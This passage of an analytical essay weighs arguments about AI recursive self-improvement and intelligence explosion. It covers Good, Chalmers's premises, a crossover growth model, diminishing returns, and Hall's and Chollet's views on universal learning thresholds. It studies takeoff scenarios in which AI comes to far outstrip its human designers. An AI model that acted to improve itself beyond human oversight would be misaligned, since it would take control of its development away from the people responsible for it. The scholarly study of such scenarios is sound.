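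Verifiers also avoid human judgement, so the judgement argument doesn't apply directly to training that relies on them. But one chapter of Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) is titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", which suggests that this training makes a model better at using abilities it already has without adding new ones. If so, a verifier would remove the limit set by human judges but not the one set by imitation. Verma's experiments used only one or a few graphics processors, though, so they are weak evidence about much larger training runs.

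### Speed and copies

An AI with enough resources can make discoveries however much work they take. In the example of taught and discovered items, 20 copies of the AI, each with the original resources, or one copy running 20 times as fast, would make the next 1,000 discoveries in 10 days, the time it took one copy to learn the first 1,000. Unlike the predictor argument or the argument from breadth, this reply can rebut the claim of a slowdown as well as the claim of a limit.

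It works only if the copies can divide up the work and nothing else holds them back. Suppose 50 of the 200 days go on experiments that must run one after another and that computers can't speed up. Doing the rest of the work twenty times faster cuts the other 150 days to 7.5, for a total of 57.5 days. That is much less than 200, but progress is still more than five times slower than when people were teaching the AI.

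The factor to make up may also be much larger than 20. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from giving a model more computing power while it answers with the gains from giving it more reinforcement learning beforehand. He found that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computing power at the answering stage. Early increases in reinforcement learning were practical because the starting level was so low, but he expected further increases to become impractical soon.

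In the forum version, *How well does RL scale*, Ord extends the comparison to whole generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computing for the first stage of training. He estimates that reinforcement learning would need to grow about 1,000,000 times to give a similar boost. A million is 100 × 100 × 100, so if computing grew at a steady exponential rate, each generation would take three times as long as before, which would be a marked slowdown but far from a halt.

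Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The lack of data is a good reason not to rely on Ord's exact figures, which are based on a few models. The falling cost is more directly relevant to how long a slow zone would last.

Growth in computing would also shorten the slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train AI models grew fivefold each year between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, developers could make up a factor of 20 in less than two years, a factor of 1,000 in a little over four, and a factor of 1,000,000 in under nine. This assumes that the computing needed for each discovery stays the same. If the easiest discoveries come first and later ones need more computing, some of the growth will only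 keep the pace of discovery constant, and all of it will if the computing needed per discovery also rises fivefold a year.

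## The view that self-improvement accelerates once an AI matches its designers

An AI that has nothing left to learn from human teaching can still benefit from better chips and algorithms. In the examples above, progress slows on the assumption that people supply those improvements at their usual pace. According to the third view, this assumption fails once an AI is as good at designing AI as its designers. It can then supply the improvements itself, and each may bring the next one sooner.

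### Good's argument

Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes that remark and credits I. J. Good with describing the mechanism in 1959. The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965.

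Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

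I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't guarantee one. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a counterexample in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, which designs one 5% more intelligent, and the gains keep halving. Each successor is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine.

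Good also assumes a more capable machine than this view requires. His machine is far better than any person at everything, but designing a better AI requires only one ability.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers defends Good's conclusion, but he splits the argument up so that critics have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

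1. There will be AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three come with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational.

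He supports the first premise by arguing that people will eventually be able to emulate the brain, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The other two premises matter more for whether human level is special.

The second depends on people producing AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that not every method is extendible. The standard way to make a human-level intelligence is to have a baby, and people can't easily improve that method to produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But he expects that programmers can improve almost any program they write, and that researchers can improve a learning algorithm and run it for longer.

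Imitation learning may have the same weakness as emulation, since past some point a closer match to human text may not make a system much more intelligent. Chalmers has two replies that would apply. One is that a method that can't be extended may still help researchers find one that can. The other, from his 2012 reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, is that the second premise needs only a small extension, enough to get from human level to slightly above it. The AI+ can then look for new methods of its own.

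The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. At two years per generation, this takes 98 years. But if each generation also thinks twice as fast as the last, the design times are 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and the whole series takes less than four years. Even if speed stopped rising after ten doublings, the series would take slightly longer than four years. Both of these shorter estimates assume that design consists entirely of thinking.

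As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers mentions Turing, who by Chalmers's account was only slightly different from an average person in design ability, but designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that one example from the beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas, can't show that returns stay high through many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. These objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

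A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of the thesis. Suppose we teach someone to be the best teacher who has ever lived. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, that person could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the human brain's capacity probably limits the process. An AI designer can change the brain as well as the lessons. The reply works for an AI that redesigns its own learning method, but less well for one that only writes better training material for a fixed method.

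Chalmers also notes that the process could start with a system far less intelligent than us, if it could design a slightly better system, which could do the same, and so on. He doesn't know of a clear example, though, and considers humans the clearest case of a system that might be able to do this. On his argument, human level matters only because the designers are human.

### An AI that could work in an AI laboratory

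Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argue in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that the explosion requires an AI that can understand its own design and think imaginatively about how to improve it. An AI that could only do household chores would not qualify, even if it was as intelligent as some people. They date the start of the explosion to the moment when a sufficiently qualified AI starts work at an AI research laboratory. Until then, they expect only "growth as usual", because the speed and depth of human thought still limit research.

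There may be no single moment when an AI matches its designers. AI companies already use their models for parts of the design work, and models can take on more of it each year. Matching the designers is still a useful standard, because it refers to a particular job and so is more specific than matching "human intelligence".

Loosemore and Goertzel use "explosion" to mean growth from human level to something like 100 or 1,000 times human level, even if it took a century. Their article replies to the futurist Anders Sandberg's list of possible limits, three of which are most relevant.

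Experiments may be slow however clever the experimenter is. Loosemore and Goertzel grant that some can't be hurried, but say a more intelligent experimenter might find a quick test that gives the same information. They also argue that research today is short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if it had also reached the limits of experimental speed. They say companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about how long experiments take.

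This shows at most that scientists are the scarcer input now. With thousands of AI scientists, experiments could easily become scarcer, and thinking faster would then help much less. Loosemore and Goertzel partly concede this when they say an AI at 1,000 times human level might produce a thousand years of science in one year, provided experiments don't become a significant constraint.

Supporters of this view think an AI that understood its own code as well as a person does would improve it more than people can, because it could connect directly to programming tools. If the software proved too complex for the AI to improve, it could develop faster hardware instead. A machine equivalent to the brain might run 1,000 times as fast, which they would consider an intelligence explosion even if the AI's thinking got no deeper.

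Scarce hardware could slow this acceleration. If the first AI to match its designers needs one of the world's best supercomputers, people might build hundreds of these machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. Loosemore and Goertzel expect the shortage to slow only the early stages, until hardware is cheap enough for developers to copy the AI in large numbers.

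Their fallback on speed and copying is more convincing than the claim that the AI will become a much better designer, since people already know how to make faster computers and more of them. But the replies depend on each other. If software is too hard to improve, the AI turns to hardware, and developing new hardware involves the slow experiments and factories that the other two replies were supposed to deal with.

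### Crossover and a simple model

*Superintelligence 6* describes Bostrom's picture of how machine intelligence grows, in which an AI first passes human level, then reaches the crossover, and later equals all of civilization.

Using a tool to improve itself is not enough to reach the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of it, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too small to notice. It becomes important only when an improvement helps with most of the work.

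A simple equation shows what happens on either side of the crossover:

dI/dt = h + cI^r

Here I is the AI's ability, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. People contribute a constant h. The AI contributes cI^r, where c is a constant and r describes the returns to ability. Doubling the AI's ability doubles its contribution if r = 1, quadruples it if r = 2, and leaves it unchanged if r = 0. If h and c both equal 1, the two contributions are equal at I = 1, the crossover. (For r = 0, they are equal at every level.) The table gives the time each stage takes.

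| Returns to ability | From 0 to 1 | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 45 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.61 | 2.86 | 11.7 |
| r = 1 | 0.69 | 1.70 | 2.2 |
| r = 2 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Human level enters this model only through h, and nothing sudden happens at the crossover. Progress there is exactly twice as fast as people would manage alone, whatever r is. Later growth depends almost entirely on r. For r = 2, ability would become infinite 0.79 time units after the crossover, so the model must stop applying before then. For r = 1, ability grows more and more like compound interest. For r = 0.5, ability rises faster and faster in absolute terms, but each tenfold increase takes longer than the one before, so whether this counts as acceleration depends on the measure used.

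In the first column, the time to reach the crossover varies by less than a factor of two across very different values of r, because people do most of the work before then. A long record of AI progress from that period would therefore be weak evidence about whether an explosion will follow.

The value of r might come from Bostrom's fraction, which is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement. Suppose the AI's design effort is proportional to its ability. Then r is 1 if difficulty stays constant, 2 if it falls in inverse proportion to ability, and 0 if it rises in proportion to ability. If difficulty rises faster than that, r is negative, and the AI contributes less as it gets more intelligent. Bostrom uses the case of falling difficulty to illustrate a takeoff. Thorstad reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold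 in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The model doesn't specify the unit of time, and Yudkowsky illustrates how much that matters with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same multiplication and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI would be held back if it had to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement, but it could avoid that wait if it could improve by rewriting its software.

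### An economy of improvers

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI could do most of the work of improving itself. Yudkowsky, who noted that Hanson had not confirmed his summary, describes Hanson's view as roughly that a single AI is insignificant next to an economy of more than seven billion people. Chips, tools and ideas come from everywhere, so the world economy would contribute most of the progress in AI for some time, even after human-equivalent AI exists. Hanson still expects much faster growth, with the economy doubling every month to every year, but he expects growth to speed up gradually as AIs take over more of the work.

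*Superintelligence 6* mentions Hanson's related question of why the argument for an explosion doesn't apply to tools that help to build better tools. People have long built such tools, and the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart explicitly proposed a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. Part of the answer is that most tools help with only a small part of the work of making better ones, as in the Google example.

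Yudkowsky replies that economic history is a poor guide here. People have never reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for their own thinking, whereas an AI could make all three kinds of improvement to itself. He also argues that substantial gains in intelligence during human evolution did not require exponentially more selection. If so, the returns for an AI should be well above those of any past economy.

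This is a good reason not to extrapolate from economic growth, but it doesn't show that one AI would outgrow the rest of the world. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* observed that projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. Bostrom's case for a sudden takeoff would require an AI project to be an exception.

Hanson's argument is a weaker objection to the claim that progress accelerates, because it is mainly about who controls the process and how abrupt it looks to a single company. Let I be the combined ability of all AIs, and h the contribution of everyone who works on them. The crossover then happens across the whole economy instead of inside one laboratory, but if r is above 1, each doubling still eventually takes less time than the one before.

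He also objected that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to matter because human intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers replies that that rate would add 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions, comparing research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded over 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to double the capacity of computer chips rose eighteenfold. He argues that replacing human researchers with AIs wouldn't help with this, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

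Thorstad is right that this undermines Bostrom's example. Bostrom got falling difficulty by assuming that AI systems double in capacity every eighteen months with constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort behind the hardware gains was far from constant, and that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence.

But rising difficulty doesn't rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the last. If AIs did the research, and each doubling of capacity let them do 15% more of it by running faster or in more copies, each doubling would take slightly less time than the one before. If it let them do twice as much, the acceleration would be dramatic. The outcome depends on how much more useful research a doubling of capacity makes possible, which drug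 approvals and chip counts don't measure. One reason for caution is that *Superintelligence 6* found surprisingly little relationship between government funding for renewable energy, which surged around 1980, and progress in the technology.

Thorstad's other evidence is more relevant. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reserves. He also asks whether anyone believes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over the fifty years when the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor. If research ability rose as slowly, doubling the hardware would improve it very little.

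Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of this, the "intelligence fizzle", in which effort w returns only log(w), so reinvesting the return achieves almost nothing. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of effort return about 6.9 units, and starting again with 1,006.9 units raises the return by less than 0.01.

However, how bad the returns look depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers noted that an argument for an explosion that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. The relevant measure for the feedback is how much AI research a system gets done, and neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure that.

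Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can run faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. New chips need mines, factories and electricity. Rapid growth often ends for such reasons. In 1960, world population was growing at an accelerating rate, and a model published that year predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth later slowed.

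Chalmers, much like Loosemore and Goertzel, argues that even if better algorithms soon run out, speed and numbers might be enough to take AI far beyond us. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks such a being would be about as far above us as we are above dogs. It would still face a bottleneck wherever its work involved building or testing something.

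Thorstad disputes the claim that an AI's intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude over many rounds of improvement. He accepts that research productivity can rise at first, and that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument therefore allows for a period of acceleration after an AI matches its designers. In the model, r could be 2 for a while and later fall below zero. How far the AI had got by then would depend on where the bottlenecks were, and neither side's arguments imply that they are near human level.

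### Which human level counts

Proponents of this view measure AI against different human benchmarks. Chalmers starts with an average person, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

The AI reaches the crossover when its output matches the combined output of everyone who improves it. Suppose the field consists of 10,000 equally good researchers. If r = 1, a single copy of the AI must be 10,000 times as good as one researcher to reach the crossover. With 10,000 copies whose work simply adds up, each copy only has to be as good as one researcher.

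Real copies would probably duplicate some work. If a group's output grows only with the square root of the number of copies, 10,000 copies produce only 100 times as much as one. Each copy would then have to be 100 times as good as a researcher if r = 1, or 10 times as good if r = 2. The level of the best researcher is not a special point in any of these cases, although reaching it might matter for another reason if a few people produce most of the important ideas.

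The point at which an AI does most of the work of improving itself depends on the price of hardware as well as on the AI's intelligence. If each copy needed a supercomputer, the AI could equal the best researcher for years while people still did most of that work. A cheaper AI could take over most of the work while each copy was worse than an ordinary engineer, but only if many mediocre researchers can replace a good one, which is doubtful for the hardest problems.

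## The view that humans crossed a threshold of general learning

Hall asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. If so, extra speed can't make up for a lack of ability. The fourth view depends on such a threshold, above which a system can improve itself without limit. Hall calls it universality, a term from the theory of computation, where a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run.

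Universality requires more than human-level intelligence. If people built an AI exactly as capable as themselves, it could build another like itself, and so on for ever, without any of them being better than the first. Hall therefore asks separately whether a universal level exists and whether people have reached it. A universal AI also need not improve quickly. It could gain one point of ability a year for ever, which would be too slow to count as an explosion.

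### The bootstrap fallacy

Many AI researchers have thought that no program could improve itself without limit, and they call the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall traces their doubt to decades of learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled at a disappointingly low level. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, listed self-improvement among its seven topics. Hall says the programs that followed either learned from experience only within an area their programmers had defined, or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

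He thinks two programs by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. The first, which Lenat described in *AM* (1976), made discoveries in mathematics using a large stock of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some directed AM to promising topics and experiments, and others scored its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness". AM added the discoveries to its vocabulary and could build on them. Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach by amazingly simple methods, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

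Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM could find new fields but not the powerful new heuristics that each field needed. Lenat tried to fix this in his second program, described in *EURISKO*, by making heuristics themselves a field for the program to explore. The program had some successes, but discovering heuristics was much harder than he had expected.

Lenat and Brown came to see representation, the form in which a program writes down its ideas, as crucial. A hypothetical example shows how it could cause a stall. Suppose a program finds new ideas by randomly changing old ones, and each part of an idea has a 50% chance of still making sense after a change. A concept with two parts would still make sense after one change in four, but a heuristic with ten parts would do so after only about one in a thousand. The same search could work well on simple concepts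 and hardly at all on heuristics.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships. According to the journalist George Johnson, it easily won the 1981 Traveller tournament with a fleet based on principles it had discovered with some help from Lenat. Lenat said he had never played the game by hand, so he probably didn't contribute much skill at it. But he may have steered the search, and the dispute over bootstrapping is about how far a program can get without such help.

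*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a simpler example of a stall, an optimizing compiler run on its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second another 3%, but after a few more passes it stops getting faster.

Hall accepts that the experimental evidence so far supports the charge of a bootstrap fallacy, but that evidence comes from particular programs, and the charge covers all possible ones. Language models have since weakened part of the evidence, because they learn from examples in almost every field people write about. However, they mostly use a learning procedure that people designed, so they don't show that a program can keep finding better ways to learn.

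### Could any learner be universal?

Hall gives two more arguments against universality. The first is that chimpanzees learn, but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. The second is that people may have a limit too. Children learn language and much else in fixed phases, then settle into a stable understanding of the world, and no individual's intelligence grows exponentially. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that universality is possible, though it would have worked equally well against powered flight before the first aeroplane.

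The second argument is about inductive bias, the assumptions a learner makes before it sees any data. A learner with strong assumptions can learn quickly, but only on problems that fit them. Weak assumptions fit more problems but make learning too slow to be useful. It seems to follow that every useful learner has limited generality.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, made a similar argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems, and concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) with an example about predicting a coin that may be biased.

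One possible rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of 1/2 before the first toss, 5/6 after four heads, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a few hundred tosses, it does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, it keeps giving about 1/2, whereas a person soon notices the pattern.

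The example shows that a learner can become much more general while giving up little, provided that the world has patterns in it. The no-free-lunch theorem also includes worlds without patterns. But the example doesn't show that generality can increase forever. Hall's evidence for that is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that can detect any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. Those approximations could still require too much computation at some point, and the theory doesn't show where.

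One strength of Hall's argument from evolution is that it draws on a real case. Evolution searches for designs and builds on what it finds, as AM did. Each new structure enlarges the space of possible designs, so by the reasoning behind the bootstrap fallacy, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, which suggests to Hall that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it. But AM judged its discoveries by heuristics that people had supplied, whereas an organism's survival doesn't depend on human judgment. Evolution also had billions of years and enormous populations. Evolution is therefore good evidence that open-ended improvement is possible, but not that an AI could achieve it quickly.

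### Von Neumann and the chimpanzees

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann described a "critical size" of complexity for machines that build other machines. Machines below this threshold tend to degenerate, while those above it, if properly arranged, can build machines more complex and more capable than themselves, and the process can become explosive. Hall says that von Neumann studied self-reproduction, which living cells could do but factories could not, because he was looking for a way past this barrier.

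Turing's comparison of minds to an atomic pile has the same structure, with ideas in place of machines. Neither man's argument shows that the critical point lies at human level. Yampolskiy says that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed for recursive self-improvement, and speculates that it is about human level. He also suggests that even human-level intelligence may not be enough, since people have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Understanding itself would be easier for an AI in one respect, because people designed its learning procedure and could give it the documentation.

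The main evidence for a threshold near human level is the difference between people and their closest relatives. Hall put the world's chimpanzee population at about 100,000, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. People live all over the planet, yet the two species separated only about five million years ago and have nearly the same genes. He concludes that our ancestors crossed "some mental watershed". Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but Hall reports that their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. He suggests that they had more specialised mental organs and lacked our general one. He acknowledges that his source on Neanderthals was already out of date, so this comparison is weaker than the one with chimpanzees.

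*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans with chimpanzees to argue that smooth progress in AI could produce a sudden change in what AI can do. Human and chimpanzee brains have largely the same parts, and the main anatomical difference is that ours are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, but the result was a species that went to the Moon.

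The supplement doesn't claim that the next increase in size will be enough. According to its figures, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion, by one unofficial estimate. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or about five successive quadruplings. If people needed only a brain four times larger, AI has already had several chances to make a similar leap. The Neanderthals are another reason to doubt that size explains the human leap. The supplement allows that the missing piece may be a new architecture, better memory or something nobody has thought of, so the argument supports the existence of thresholds much better than any prediction of when an AI will reach one.

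### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection did little to favour them. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they would probably find such changes earlier, while the systems were weak in other ways, and progress would look more gradual.

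Richard Ngo examines Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, and a commenter gave him a helpful example. Someone who has studied physics for years takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. A graph of their ability at algebra would show a sudden jump, although their ability at physics, which they had been trying to learn, did not jump. Human technology may have appeared suddenly for the same reason.

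AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that selection for human-like success could probably have produced somewhat less capable versions of us with chimpanzee-sized brains. It also questions whether humans succeed because their individual minds are much better. Their success may come mainly from group intelligence, since language and other innovations let groups share what their members discover.

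A group can know things that no member could work out alone. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, describes how the Central Inuit depended on tailored caribou clothing, snow houses that stayed at about 10°C inside, and carved soapstone lamps that burned seal fat to survive in the Arctic. A very intelligent person who arrived in winter without this knowledge would be unlikely to work it out in time to survive.

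However, culture itself could have a threshold. Suppose people copy a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill is lost the first time somebody copies it wrongly. The skill then lasts an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p) copies, counting the failed one, which is 10 copies at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Ngo uses the step from 90% to 95% to suggest that culture may become useful quite abruptly as other abilities improve. A commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty, so a species would learn to pass on fishing long before it could pass on house-building, and the total number of skills might still rise smoothly.

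Ngo assigned probabilities to three possible main reasons why animals lack advanced culture: it isn't much use to them without other abilities (40%), evolution selects poorly for skills that need several participants (45%), or cultural skills are too complex (15%). He also gave only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful, because he expects them to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. He calls his estimates very rough, and they mainly show that Christiano's reply can be partly right without making a jump in AI unlikely.

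Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump has no bearing on AI. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad rise in ability. He estimates that a human brain makes about two learning updates a second, or 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Before culture, what each animal learned was lost when it died. Culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution if it preserves even one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns. On this account, individual brains could improve smoothly while learning began to accumulate enormously faster across generations.

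Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste because developers put most of their computing into one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. His figures treat a brain update and an evolutionary update as roughly comparable, which is hard to justify, but the gap between the figures is so large that his conclusion would hold even if they were far off. He still thinks AI could take off quickly if it contributes to AI research or seeks out its own training data, but he objects to using human evolution as evidence for a fast takeoff.

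### A community of researchers

Hall's best evidence for universality also comes from groups. The scientific community outlives its members and can replace its theories when individuals get stuck in one way of thinking, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. Anyone who can build a human-level AI can build a community of them, so he concludes that universality is possible and that we already have at least one example.

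That goes a little further than the evidence. Science has not yet reached a limit, but a few centuries of progress can't show that none exists. Hall also says that science and technology have improved themselves exponentially, but some of that improvement comes from the growing number of researchers.

Hall places the average individual just below universality. He says that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which he considers consistent with roughly 1% of people becoming scientists or engineers. (On the usual scale, only about 0.4% score that high.) Hall points out that IQ tests don't measure innovation, so 140 is a rough marker of research ability at best. His main conclusion, which doesn't depend on that number, is that there must be a community of AIs at the level of research scientists before self-improvement can compound without limit. He therefore expected a slower takeoff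 than other writers did.

Developers could make many copies of a good AI, but the copies might not form an effective community. Hall argues that a community succeeds partly because its members have different biases, so somebody may have the right one when everybody else is wrong. His example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. If any one way of thinking has a 5% chance of solving a problem, a thousand copies that all think the same way still have a 5% chance, while 50 researchers with independent approaches have a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. Developers can vary the copies' training and instructions, but copies that learned from the same text may share blind spots that are hard to remove.

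Hall expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI. Language models became useful programmers quite early. This weakens his reason for expecting a long delay between human-level AI and AI that can work on AI, though writing code is only part of research.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet thought the important community was civilisation itself. In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, he argues that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. He wrote that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". He expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, but thought a single AI, like a single person, could not build something greater than itself. AIs would join the existing process of improvement, which he believed had been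 roughly linear, without changing its pace much.

Yudkowsky replied that a similar argument would have ruled out humans. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest don't build rockets, but humans, with somewhat different brains, achieved far more in the same world. Children's need for culture also doesn't show that every mind must get its abilities that way. Human children have always grown up among people, so natural selection had no occasion to favor brains that could manage without culture.

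He also doubted that many human brains together are as powerful as they sound. In one public chess match, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. The match does show that the abilities of many brains don't simply add up. But a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, while scientists can pursue many ideas at once and keep the ones that work. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players, so his own skill came partly from chess culture.

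The sharpest disagreement was over Chollet's claim that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky imagined running AI researchers 1,000 times as fast while their computers ran at the ordinary speed. He guessed that this might make progress 50 times as fast, and that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed it up by a factor of five at most. These are guesses, but Chollet is right only if faster researchers would barely speed up progress, which seems implausible when so much of their work is thinking and programming. Even if civilisation is what improves itself, faster or better minds can make it improve faster.

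Yudkowsky objected to Chollet's claim of linear progress by pointing to the exponential growth of the world economy. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracy for this. If Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, replacing the bureaucracy with AIs would help less than Yudkowsky expected.

### What an AI inherits

When our ancestors became capable of cumulative culture, they could learn what earlier generations had discovered, add to it and pass on the result. A language model does the first of these during its initial training, so Pope thinks that developers have already given AI the jump that culture gave humans. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly agrees. It says that language, science and industry may not act as thresholds for AIs, because AIs had some knowledge of all three from the start.

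Adding to culture is a separate ability, and so is keeping the additions. What a model works out while answering a question is usually lost to later models unless somebody saves it or developers use it in training. In this respect, a model is still a little like an animal whose learning dies with it. The supplement suggests that improving long-term memory and continual learning might produce a sudden gain. Pope's reasoning implies that the size of the gain would depend on how much useful learning is now lost. If one in ten useful discoveries now reaches the next model, saving all of them would make accumulation ten times as fast, which is a large change but far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

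An AI that had absorbed all of human culture but could add nothing to it would still be below Hall's threshold, as AM was once its heuristics stopped helping. To be above the threshold, an AI would have to make discoveries that help it make further discoveries, without relying on people to choose the direction or recognise what matters. But if Hall is right that the scientific community is already universal, an AI company's staff and models together could keep improving the models without limit, even if no single model was a universal learner.

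## Can a system trained only on human examples outperform the people who produced them?

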